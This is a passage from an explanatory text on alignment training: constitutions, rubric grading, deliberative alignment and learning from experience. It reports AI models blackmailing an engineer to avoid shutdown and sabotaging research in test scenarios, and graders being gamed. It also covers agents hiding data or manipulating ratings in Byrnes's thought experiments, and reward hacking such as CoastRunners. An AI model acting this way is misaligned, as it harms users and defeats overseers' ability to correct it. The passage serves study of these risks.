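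How a model behaves in fiction may also be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. A model that kills a troll in Zork is following the conventions of the genre, as many decent players have. Another might play a virtuous hero and then cut corners when a real task gets difficult. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) therefore moves the comparison into simulated workplaces with their own databases and file systems. Its 4,128 scenarios set task success against 847 rules drawn from sources such as the EU's data protection law and common security standards. Although the workplaces are invented, a deployed agent would have to follow these rules.

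## Training language models on written principles

Students took six months to mark the harmful actions in 25 text games, and nobody could mark every conversation a chatbot might have. Developers therefore write down in ordinary language how a model should behave, and a language model does much of the marking by applying these rules to many thousands of answers. Its judgements provide the training signal, as human comparisons did in the methods described earlier.

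### From a list of principles to a reward

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced this approach at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They started with a model that had learned to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and wrote a list of short principles, which they called a *constitution*. The training works as follows:

1. The helpful model drafts an answer to a request designed to provoke harm. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
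2. The model critiques its draft under a principle picked at random. It points out that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. The model revises its answer and now advises against the hacking. Steps 2 and 3 happen four times for each request.
4. A new model learns to imitate the revised answers, along with helpful answers to ordinary requests.
5. This new model writes two answers to each harmful request, and another model picks the better one under a random principle. One principle favours the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.
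6. A reward model learns to predict these choices. It also learns from people's comparisons of how helpful answers are.
7. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

People supplied 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, but a model made all 182,831 comparisons about harm.

In step 5, the comparing model gives each answer a probability of being the better one. If it gives answer A an 80% probability, the Bradley-Terry formula fits best when A's score is log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39 points, higher than B's. When Bai and colleagues let the comparing model write out its reasoning first, it usually became almost certain. At 99%, the best-fitting gap is 4.6 points. Models trained on such confident comparisons learned to give extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results by keeping every probability between 40% and 60%, which limits the gap to 0.41 points.

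In comparison tests, people found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human judgements of harm. The older models often avoided sensitive subjects with replies like "I can't answer that", because human raters had rewarded such replies, while the new models usually explained their objections. This gave the new models some advantage in the tests, since Bai and colleagues had told the people comparing answers to prefer an explanation to an equally harmless evasion.

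Too much of this training made models scold users or add "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to provocative requests. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. With human feedback, the same correction could have required tens of thousands of new judgements. The method made values easier to change but did not settle whose values to use, since they had chosen the principles informally for research.

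Developers now work from much longer documents. Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the document relies more on reasoning from principles than on rigid rules, but keeps a few absolute bans, such as on helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic uses it to write training examples and rank answers. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, but wants its models to follow a chain of command that includes the spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, but does not want its models to pursue that goal independently.

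### Scoring an answer against a rubric

A principle such as "be helpful" applies to every request, but what counts as helpful depends on the question. A *rubric* lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object, with the rubric adapted to the question.

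A grading model checks each criterion, and the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, and each w is a weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. Suppose a user asks whether a business plan for a café is ready to show to a bank, and the plan leaves out the rent. An invented rubric with these weights could score three answers like this:

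| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that the rent is missing | 1.0 | Yes | No | No |
| Explains what banks look for | 0.7 | No | Yes | No |
| Suggests a clearer layout | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids promising that the bank will lend | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | **0.66** | **0.66** | **0.10** |

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares answers to the same question by subtracting their average reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. This gives 0.71 for A and B and −1.41 for C. Training therefore encourages A and B equally, although B missed the one problem that would make the application fail. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that adding up the weights can give very different answers the same reward. They instead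 estimate overall quality from the pattern of verdicts, using the kind of statistical model that examiners use for test questions. With a small language model, this raised the average score on four sets of questions by 1.7 points.

Writing a rubric for every question by hand would be slow, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models write them, usually from a reference answer. They trained a small model on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. With a grader that simply rated answers from 1 to 10, the trained model scored 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the grader had a reference answer, and to 35.9% when it had a rubric based on that answer. Rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8%. The best results came from letting the grader read the whole rubric and choose one overall score, which avoids fixed weights but makes the score harder to explain.

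### Graders that give too much credit

A model may learn to satisfy the grader without writing better answers. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to grade answers both during training and in their main evaluation, so an improvement in that evaluation could partly reflect the grader's mistakes. They also found gains on multiple-choice science questions, where a lenient grader is less of a problem.

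In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with either GPT-4o mini or a stronger grader, and had three leading models check the results. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training grader newly marked as met and measured the share that all three checkers rejected. With GPT-4o mini and medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

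Both graders made the same three kinds of mistakes. Sometimes they gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. If the café rubric had required both the missing rent and the missing wages, for example, they might have given credit for the rent alone. They also sometimes inferred things that the answer never stated, or accepted a remark on roughly the right topic. The three kinds were about equally common.

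A better grader is therefore a partial solution. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes another, which is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step. A model might learn to begin every answer with a neat summary because this earns credit for being "well organised". If that criterion counts only half the time, the summary earns credit less reliably. Within each step, the grader applies the same criteria to all answers to the same question, so the comparison between them stays fair.

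In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment with all the criteria included, the training grader's score for the model kept rising, to 72%, while a stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% and then fell. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger grader's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%. On science questions, it raised that average from 50.4% to 57.4%, but the stronger grader's score still fell about 16 points from its peak, compared with about 22 points with all the criteria included.

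Even a perfect grader can only check what is in the rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the stronger grader, judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model had become more thorough, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less accurate, concise and relevant. Criteria for accuracy and length would help, provided the designers think to include them and the grader can check the facts.

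### Reasoning over the policy before answering

In Constitutional AI, the final model learns from revised answers and scores, and has to work out the principles behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a more direct method for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety examples.
2. Give it requests together with the relevant safety policy, and collect answers whose reasoning refers to the policy. A grader with access to the policy filters out bad ones.
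3. Remove the policy from these examples and train the model to reproduce both the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the policy without seeing it.
4. Use reinforcement learning, with a reward model that can read the policy, to improve the reasoning.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user sends a coded message asking how to pay for a pornographic website without the police tracing them. The model decodes the message, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses. Training on refusals alone might have taught it to recognise suspicious phrases, which the code would have hidden.

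OpenAI trained o1 this way and reported that it was better than GPT-4o at both refusing malicious requests and answering harmless ones. But o1 could also reason at length about any subject, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning the policy. In later tests by OpenAI, GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Instant in 82%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Models that reason longer generally did better, but the older models were at some disadvantage because OpenAI had changed the spec since training them.

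### When principles conflict

A model can't follow all its principles if following one means breaking another. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such conflicts. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then used language models to write requests that forced a choice between two of these values. In some versions, the user already strongly favoured one value. This produced more than 300,000 requests, which they gave to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

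A grader scored each answer on each value, from 0 for strong opposition to 6 for strong support. At least two models differed clearly on more than 220,000 requests, and most models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. For example, one request was about whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities. Claude Opus 4's answer favoured the lower price, while GPT-4.1's stressed profitability.

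Models from different companies might disagree simply because their developers want different things. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, which covers all of them. Graders found a problem with all five answers for 0.7% of requests when the answers were similar, and for 9.7% when the models disagreed most. If five quite different answers all have problems, the fault may be in the spec.

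One conflict was between the principle "assume best intentions" and the spec's safety limits. Suppose a user asks how burglars open a common type of lock and gives no reason. Explaining may help a burglar, but refusing treats a locksmith or a novelist as a suspect. In the cases that Zhang and colleagues found, the spec's section on restricted content didn't list the relevant risk, so models had no clear basis for putting either principle first. Developers could fix any one conflict by adding a rule or an example, and they can find conflicts by checking where models disagree.

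Ambiguity is harder to remove, because the graders also have to interpret the principles. For example, a parent asked an OpenAI model for a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college. The grader o3 accepted the model's course because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out well-established science made it inaccurate. Across 5,000 answers, any two of the three graders agreed 68–77% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report an overall agreement of 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When graders like these supply the reward, the developer's choice of grader partly determines what a principle means in practice.

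One reply is that human raters also interpret their instructions differently, and that a written document at least lets outsiders see and criticise what the developer asked for. Bai and colleagues made a similar argument in 2022, noting that nobody can usefully summarise tens of thousands of separate ratings.

The test doesn't show how often such problems arise in ordinary use, since Zhang and colleagues chose requests that would cause conflict. They also took the values from Claude's conversations and mostly used Claude models to measure disagreement, and this may have affected which differences they found.

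### Teaching the reasons

Developers can add rules for each conflict they find, but new situations will keep coming up. Two studies that Anthropic published in May 2026 therefore tested whether models behave better in unfamiliar situations if they also learn the reasons behind the rules.

Both used tests in which an AI agent at a fictional company can protect itself or its goal by doing something wrong. In one, the agent learns from company email that an engineer is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the engineer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) think this was mainly because nearly all of the models' safety training had used ordinary chats, in which the models had no tools to act with.

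Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of examples. They then measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in three tests designed to elicit these behaviours. The amounts of text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
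| An AI resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resists and discusses its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The examples with reasons worked much better than those without, even though the AI behaved well in both. However, Kutasov and colleagues produced the examples with reasons by telling the model to be open, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training, but the answers may still have shown better judgement as well as fuller explanations.

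The advice examples are the most interesting because the user faces the dilemma and the AI doesn't have to act. In one, a security engineer at a power company wonders whether to let automatic defences cut off more of the network without human approval. The AI suggests what to investigate first and leaves the decision to the people responsible. Although such conversations look nothing like the blackmail test, training on them reduced misconduct by the same amount as training on 28 times as much text about AIs resisting temptation. The quality of the answers was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, misconduct was 19%.

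The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour. Training on examples that resembled the three tests reduced misconduct on those tests but not more generally, so a developer who relied on such examples could get good test results from a model that still misbehaved elsewhere.

In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

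In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used documents of this kind to test how explanations affect what a model learns from examples. They first trained two copies of a small model on different documents about an AI's cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preferences by the value of affordable things, and the other's by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the AI expressed these preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The cheese conversations had covered none of these topics, so the explanations had changed how the models generalised from identical examples.

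Li and colleagues then wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort an agent's judgement. They trained two larger models on documents about it and on simple conversations, and tested them as email agents in the fictional company:

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
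| Conversations with written reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to these results, so explanations didn't replace examples. The advantage of combining them may also depend on how much data a developer has, since Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misconduct from written reasoning alone when it was trained on many more conversations. The tests put the models in new situations, but the spec had already dealt directly with their subject, the fear of being shut down.

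Li and colleagues also compared three specs with the same five core rules. One gave only the rules, another added reasons, and the third added more detailed rules until it was as long as the second. Both longer versions reduced misconduct, but reasons were better than extra rules at preventing models from twisting a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with only the core rules, 12% with extra rules and 2% with reasons.

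### Good answers and good conduct

A model that has read a great deal about ethics should be able to write well about it, but this doesn't show how the model will act. Both May studies, however, measured what models did when they had a chance to cause harm. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the experimental models that knew the constitution best tended to blackmail less, so they had learned more than how to recite it.

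However, the same study also found that, after the training, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Some of the good conduct therefore seems to depend on the model playing the Claude character, which it doesn't always do.

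Claude Opus 4.5 had a misconduct rate of 0% on the three tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee safety in other situations. They also don't expect their methods to stop a model from exploiting flawed rewards in other parts of its training. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI. These cases show that serious misconduct still happens, but they don't measure how often it happens.

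## Taking rewards from the system's own experience

The graders in the last section, whether people or AI models, judged an answer by reading it. Some answers don't need a grader because a computer can check them. It can run a program that a model wrote, or compare the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer. Researchers call the result of such a check a *verifiable reward*. Some want to go further and reward AI systems for measurable effects in the world, such as a user's lower heart rate or better exam results.

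### Eight attempts at one problem

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Developers collect questions with correct answers but no worked solutions. The model writes its own reasoning and an answer, and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The group-relative method described earlier then gives these scores:

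- each correct attempt: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73
- each wrong attempt: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Training makes the text of the two correct attempts more likely and the text of the six wrong ones less likely, with three times as much weight on each success as on each failure. If only one attempt had succeeded, it would have scored 2.65, so rare successes count for more. If all eight had succeeded or all had failed, every score would be 0 and the model would learn nothing, so a problem is useful only if the model solves it sometimes but not always.

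The score applies to the whole attempt, so if a model makes two mistakes that cancel out, it gets full credit for both. Formal proofs avoid this, because a program checks every step. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

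A model can't use flattery to get a higher score from a proof checker, as it can with human raters. But models sometimes cheat on automatic checks, for instance by changing a program's tests. Nobody has a program that can check whether a reply was kind or fair, so verifiable rewards can make a model much better at mathematics without teaching it anything about ethics.

### A model that sets its own problems

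People still have to supply the problems. Zhao and colleagues compared their models with others that had trained on between 2,000 and 484,000 problems. They worry that good problems will become scarce, and that a system that surpasses people may learn little from problems people write. In Absolute Zero, one model therefore both sets the problems and solves them.

Each problem is about a short computer program, its input and its output. The model sees part of this and has to work out the rest. For a program that doubles a number and adds 3, the three kinds of problem could look like this:

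| Kind of problem | What the model sees | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input 5 | The output, 13 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 13 | An input that gives 13 |
| Induction | A short description, and the examples 1 → 5 and 2 → 7 | A program that also works on hidden examples, such as 10 → 23 |

The model proposes a program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the correct output. The computer rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages or give different outputs when run twice. Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single example, a program that returns its input.

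The model also earns a reward for setting a good problem. If s is the share of its own attempts that succeed, the reward is

r = 0 if s is 0 or 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

When the model sets itself a problem, it earns a reward of 0.75 if it solves the problem in two attempts out of eight, and 0.125 if it solves it in seven. Impossible and trivial problems earn nothing. Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward to problems the model can barely solve. The reward for such problems depends partly on luck. If the model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, all eight attempts will fail in about two cases out of three, and the problem will earn 0. If exactly one attempt succeeds, it will earn 0.875.

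Zhao and colleagues trained a version of the Chinese model Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and compared it with others of the same size that had learned from problems chosen by people:

| Model | Programming | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Trained on 57,000 chosen problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Trained on 484,000 chosen problems | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

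Absolute Zero had the highest average, and its mathematics score rose by 15 points although it had practised only on programs. The models trained on human-chosen mathematics problems were still better at mathematics. Larger models gained more from the method: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

The reward for setting good problems contributed little to this. When Zhao and colleagues stopped training another version of the model to set problems and just asked it for them, its average fell only from 46.8 to 45.4. The "zero" in the name is also misleading, because Qwen2.5 had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code. Absolute Zero shows that such a model can improve without further human examples, but it doesn't show that the model could have started without any.

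Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to Meta's Llama 3.1, which gained only 3.2 points. While reasoning about a problem, this model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers call this an "uh-oh moment" and report several worrying passages of this kind.

One such sentence is weak evidence that the model had acquired a goal. Language models learn from text that includes plenty of science fiction, and Zhao and colleagues report only that such passages appeared occasionally, so it is hard to tell whether the training caused them. But nothing in the training discouraged them, since the reward depended on the answer and its format. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people still need to oversee a system that learns without human data.

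### Rewarding effects instead of opinions

David Silver led the research behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero. In April 2025, he and Richard Sutton proposed extending this kind of learning to almost everything. They argue that AI systems trained mainly on human data can't go far beyond what people already know. For example, a system that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits. People moved past such ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AI systems must do the same.

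Silver and Sutton have a similar objection to human ratings. Raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, as when a cook reads a cake recipe and decides whether it looks good. If the recipe is unusual but excellent, the cook may reject it, and the system will learn not to suggest it. They would rather have someone bake the cake and report how it tastes. They call such signals *grounded rewards* because the signals measure an action's effects. Other examples are exam results for a language tutor, carbon dioxide levels for a climate scientist and the strength of a new material for an engineer.

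An agent that learned this way would keep learning for months or years. A health assistant could follow a user's sleep and exercise through a fitness tracker and accept a bad week if that led to better health later. It could also build a *world model* to predict the effects of its actions, such as how recommending a gym would change the user's heart rate.

Silver and Sutton accept that maximising one such signal wouldn't reliably make an agent do what people want. They therefore suggest calculating the reward with a second neural network, which takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and selects the signals that count towards the user's goal. If the user asks for help getting fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The network is then adjusted based on the user's satisfaction.

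Suppose (the figures are invented) that a health assistant gets a weekly reward equal to the fall in resting heart rate, in beats per minute, plus the average hours of sleep per night, plus the average number of steps per day, in thousands. It can recommend two exercise plans:

| | Fall in heart rate | Hours of sleep | Thousands of steps | Reward with equal weights | Reward with adjusted weights |
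|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard plan | 6 | 6 | 14 | 26 | 37 |
| Gentle plan | 4 | 8 | 9 | 21 | 40.5 |

With equal weights, the assistant recommends the hard plan. After a few weeks the user reports feeling exhausted, so the second network raises the weight for sleep to 4 and lowers the weight for steps to 0.5. The gentle plan now gets a higher reward, so the assistant switches to it.

The system optimises at two levels. The assistant maximises the weighted signals, while the second network adjusts the weights to satisfy the user. The user only has to give an occasional rating, and the tracker provides the rest of the data. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback can guide a lot of independent learning this way. The designer also wouldn't have to get the weights right in advance.

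### An agent that influences its judge

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align reinforcement learning agents with human interests, agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents could become extremely capable. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that their plan would produce an agent that doesn't care whether people live or die.

An agent could increase a reward based on measured signals without making the user's life better. If the reward counts steps, the agent could attach the step tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts sleep, the agent could drug the user, and if it depends on a Spanish exam, the agent could bribe the examiner. A sufficiently powerful agent could force the user to exercise endlessly and prevent anyone from switching the agent off.

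Byrnes argues that adding the user's opinion to the reward doesn't solve this, because the agent can also influence that opinion. It could threaten the user into giving good ratings, or find a flaw in how the system records them. If the reward depends on signs of happiness or distress, the agent could change the person so that they show more happiness and less distress.

The second network does not prevent this. The assistant maximises the weighted signals and not the ratings, but the ratings determine the weights, so it still has a reason to influence them. Suppose the assistant in the example can predict that the exhausted user is about to complain. Measured with the current, equal weights, the switch to the gentle plan would lose 5 points a week, or 260 over a year. If the assistant plans a year ahead using those weights, it would do better to prevent the complaint whenever doing so loses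 fewer than 260 points, perhaps by hiding how badly the user has been sleeping. If it instead maximises whatever reward it will receive later, it would favour this particular change, because the new weights give 40.5 points a week instead of 26. But it would then have a reason to steer the user towards whichever ratings lead to the weights that give the most points.

The robot in the off-switch game accepted correction because it treated the owner's response as evidence about its real goal. An agent that only maximises its reward treats a correction as another event that raises or lowers its total.

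Byrnes compares the range of rewards available to the second network to a snake pit. If every combination of heart rate, sleep, steps and so on leads to terrible behaviour when a powerful agent maximises it, a clever way of choosing between them won't help. In *Foom & Doom 2*, also from 2025, Byrnes expects such failures to become a serious problem again in future agents because their reward functions will be written in code rather than ordinary language.

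This last point is debatable, because developers already use language models to grade answers against written principles, and Silver and Sutton's second network could contain such a model. The model would at least recognise that a tracker on a paint shaker doesn't count as exercise. Byrnes replies that learning inside the reward function may change how an agent games the reward but won't stop the gaming. The overly generous graders described in the last section are evidence for this, although their mistakes were much smaller than the ones Byrnes fears.

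### Whether people could correct it in time

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and they expect systems that don't reason like humans to be harder to understand. But they think learning from experience also has advantages for safety.

Silver and Sutton suggest that people could correct a bad reward gradually. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI that has to make as many paperclips as possible uses up the whole Earth to do it. Under their proposal, signs of human concern could change the reward long before that happened, much as a manager changes a sales target when staff start to game it. They add that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, any more than it does with people. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver didn't claim to have the answers and called for an enormous amount of further research.

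Byrnes agrees that correction works now. If an agent misbehaves, its developers switch it off, change the reward and try again. But an agent that plans well enough will expect this and prepare for it. It could behave well until they could no longer switch it off. The developers might also train away each bad behaviour they saw and wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem.

A young agent could well learn to avoid threats and deception before it becomes powerful, because its first clumsy attempts would fail, annoy the user and lower its reward. But the same training could instead teach it to avoid only the manipulation that the user notices, since a user can't complain about false sleep figures without knowing that they are false.

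Silver and Sutton also point out that an agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change. It could work around broken equipment, or notice that it is upsetting people and stop. But whether it stops depends on the reward, and an agent that can work around broken equipment could use the same skill to get around an off switch.

Finally, they argue that the physical world would slow such systems down. A trial of a new drug takes months or years, however clever the AI that designed the drug, and this may limit how fast AI can improve itself. The argument is plausible for medicine, but it doesn't apply to mathematics and programming, where computers can check millions of attempts a day, or to anything an agent can learn in a simulator.

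Sutton has also questioned whether people should expect AI to be hostile. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton pointed out that these systems don't exist yet and suggested that people may be projecting their fears onto them. Byrnes replies that Silver and Sutton predict in their own paper what future AI systems will be able to do, so it should also be possible to reason about what those systems will want.

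The most extreme cases, such as forced exercise, are thought experiments about agents far more powerful than a fitness app. An agent can also influence the person giving feedback in more ordinary ways. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 had learned to please users with praise, without threats or long-term plans. The strongest part of Byrnes's argument is that anyone who proposes a reward should write it down in detail and ask what an agent could do to raise it. Byrnes thinks a safe reward probably exists but that nobody knows what it is.

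### A company built on the idea

Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, 2026). In April 2026, the London company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. This was Europe's largest ever first round of venture funding, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Three of the six new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. Several other new companies also aim to build *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, but Kahn singles out Ineffable for its commitment to reinforcement learning. The company had no product when it chose Google to supply its computing in June (Stanciuc, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, 2026).

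Ineffable's plan is more radical than Absolute Zero. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* (Huang and Lin) announces an investment by the venture capital firm Sequoia and describes the goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movements to major intellectual breakthroughs. It would have no *pre-training*, the stage in which language models learn to predict human text. However, the technology news site The Decoder reports that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, think language models can still go a long way.

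Silver defended the plan's safety in WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), saying that Ineffable will develop its agents in simulations, where researchers can watch how the agents treat others, including less intelligent beings. This is an advantage over learning among people, since a cruel agent will have hurt only simulated victims. But by watching agents, researchers can learn only that a reward was bad, and they would still need to find a good one. An agent might also treat weaker beings well in the simulation because it gains from their cooperation, and stop once it no longer needs them.

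Leaving out human text also removes a source of good behaviour. Byrnes thinks a current language model's apparent kindness is some evidence that it will act kindly, because it has learned to imitate people, and most people care about others. An agent that learns only from rewards hasn't learned to imitate people. If it watches someone queue for ice cream, it learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but not that pushing in is wrong. The methods in the last section wouldn't be available at first either, because a system has to understand language before anyone can train it on written principles. Ineffable's researchers would have to design the simulation so that agents benefit from being considerate, through the rewards or through other agents' reactions.

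## How learners exploit a flawed reward

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for this. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company's researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way round the track and did not finish the race, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

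The agent had learned its task well, since it earned more points than anyone could by completing the course normally. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that wasn't potential-based. These points changed which policy was best, as did the bonus that sent Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle in circles. The reward came with the game and wasn't written by OpenAI's researchers. The score in many games only roughly matches what players care about, unlike the result of a chess game.

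### A definition of reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the reward in a way its designers did not intend. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the idea an exact form in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They distinguish the true reward, which measures what the designers want, from the proxy reward, which the agent trains on. J stands for a policy's expected return. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

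J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

In the boat race, π is a policy that finishes the course and π′ is one that circles in the lagoon. Switching from π to π′ raises the score but worsens the boat's performance in the race.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a designer can almost never avoid this by leaving details out of the reward if the agent can choose any policy, including policies that involve chance. The simplified reward will reverse some of the true reward's comparisons between policies unless it is one of two kinds. One ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, so it doesn't simplify anything. The other gives every policy the same return, so the agent can't learn from it.

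In an invented example, the owner of a cleaning robot values a clean kitchen and a clean bathroom equally, at 1 point each, but the designer gives the robot 1 point for the kitchen and 0.9 for the bathroom.

| Chance of cleaning the kitchen | Chance of cleaning the bathroom | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.950 |
| 60% | 39% | 0.99 | 0.951 |

The second policy gives up slightly more bathroom cleaning than it gains in kitchen cleaning. This leaves the owner worse off but raises the proxy return. An exchange like this exists whenever the proxy's weights are not proportional to the true ones. Leaving out a feature gives it a weight of zero, so most simplified rewards have the same problem.

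A hackable reward can make a change for the worse look like progress, but training may never find that change. In the cleaning example, the best policy under both rewards is to clean both rooms every time, so a robot that finished learning would serve its owner perfectly. The proxy would also be safe if the robot could only clean each room always or never, because the two rewards never rank any two of those four policies in opposite orders. Designers still can't rule out hacking just by choosing a sensible simplification, so they have to watch what the agent does.

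A rising reward doesn't show that a model is improving, even when the reward comes from an automatic check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies the definition to language models whose answers a program accepts or rejects. The reward depends on the share of answers the program accepts, including wrong answers that fool it. Suppose that at first 30% of answers are correct and 5% are hacks, so the program accepts 35%. Later, 25% are correct and 40% are hacks, so it accepts 65%. The average reward has nearly doubled, but the model has become less accurate.

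### Optimising past the peak

Reward models have a similar weakness, because their errors matter more the harder an agent optimises against them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences. They then trained a language model on a small reward model's scores and checked its answers with the large reward model.

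At first, both scores rose. After a while, the small model's score kept rising but the large model's score fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the large model's score:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

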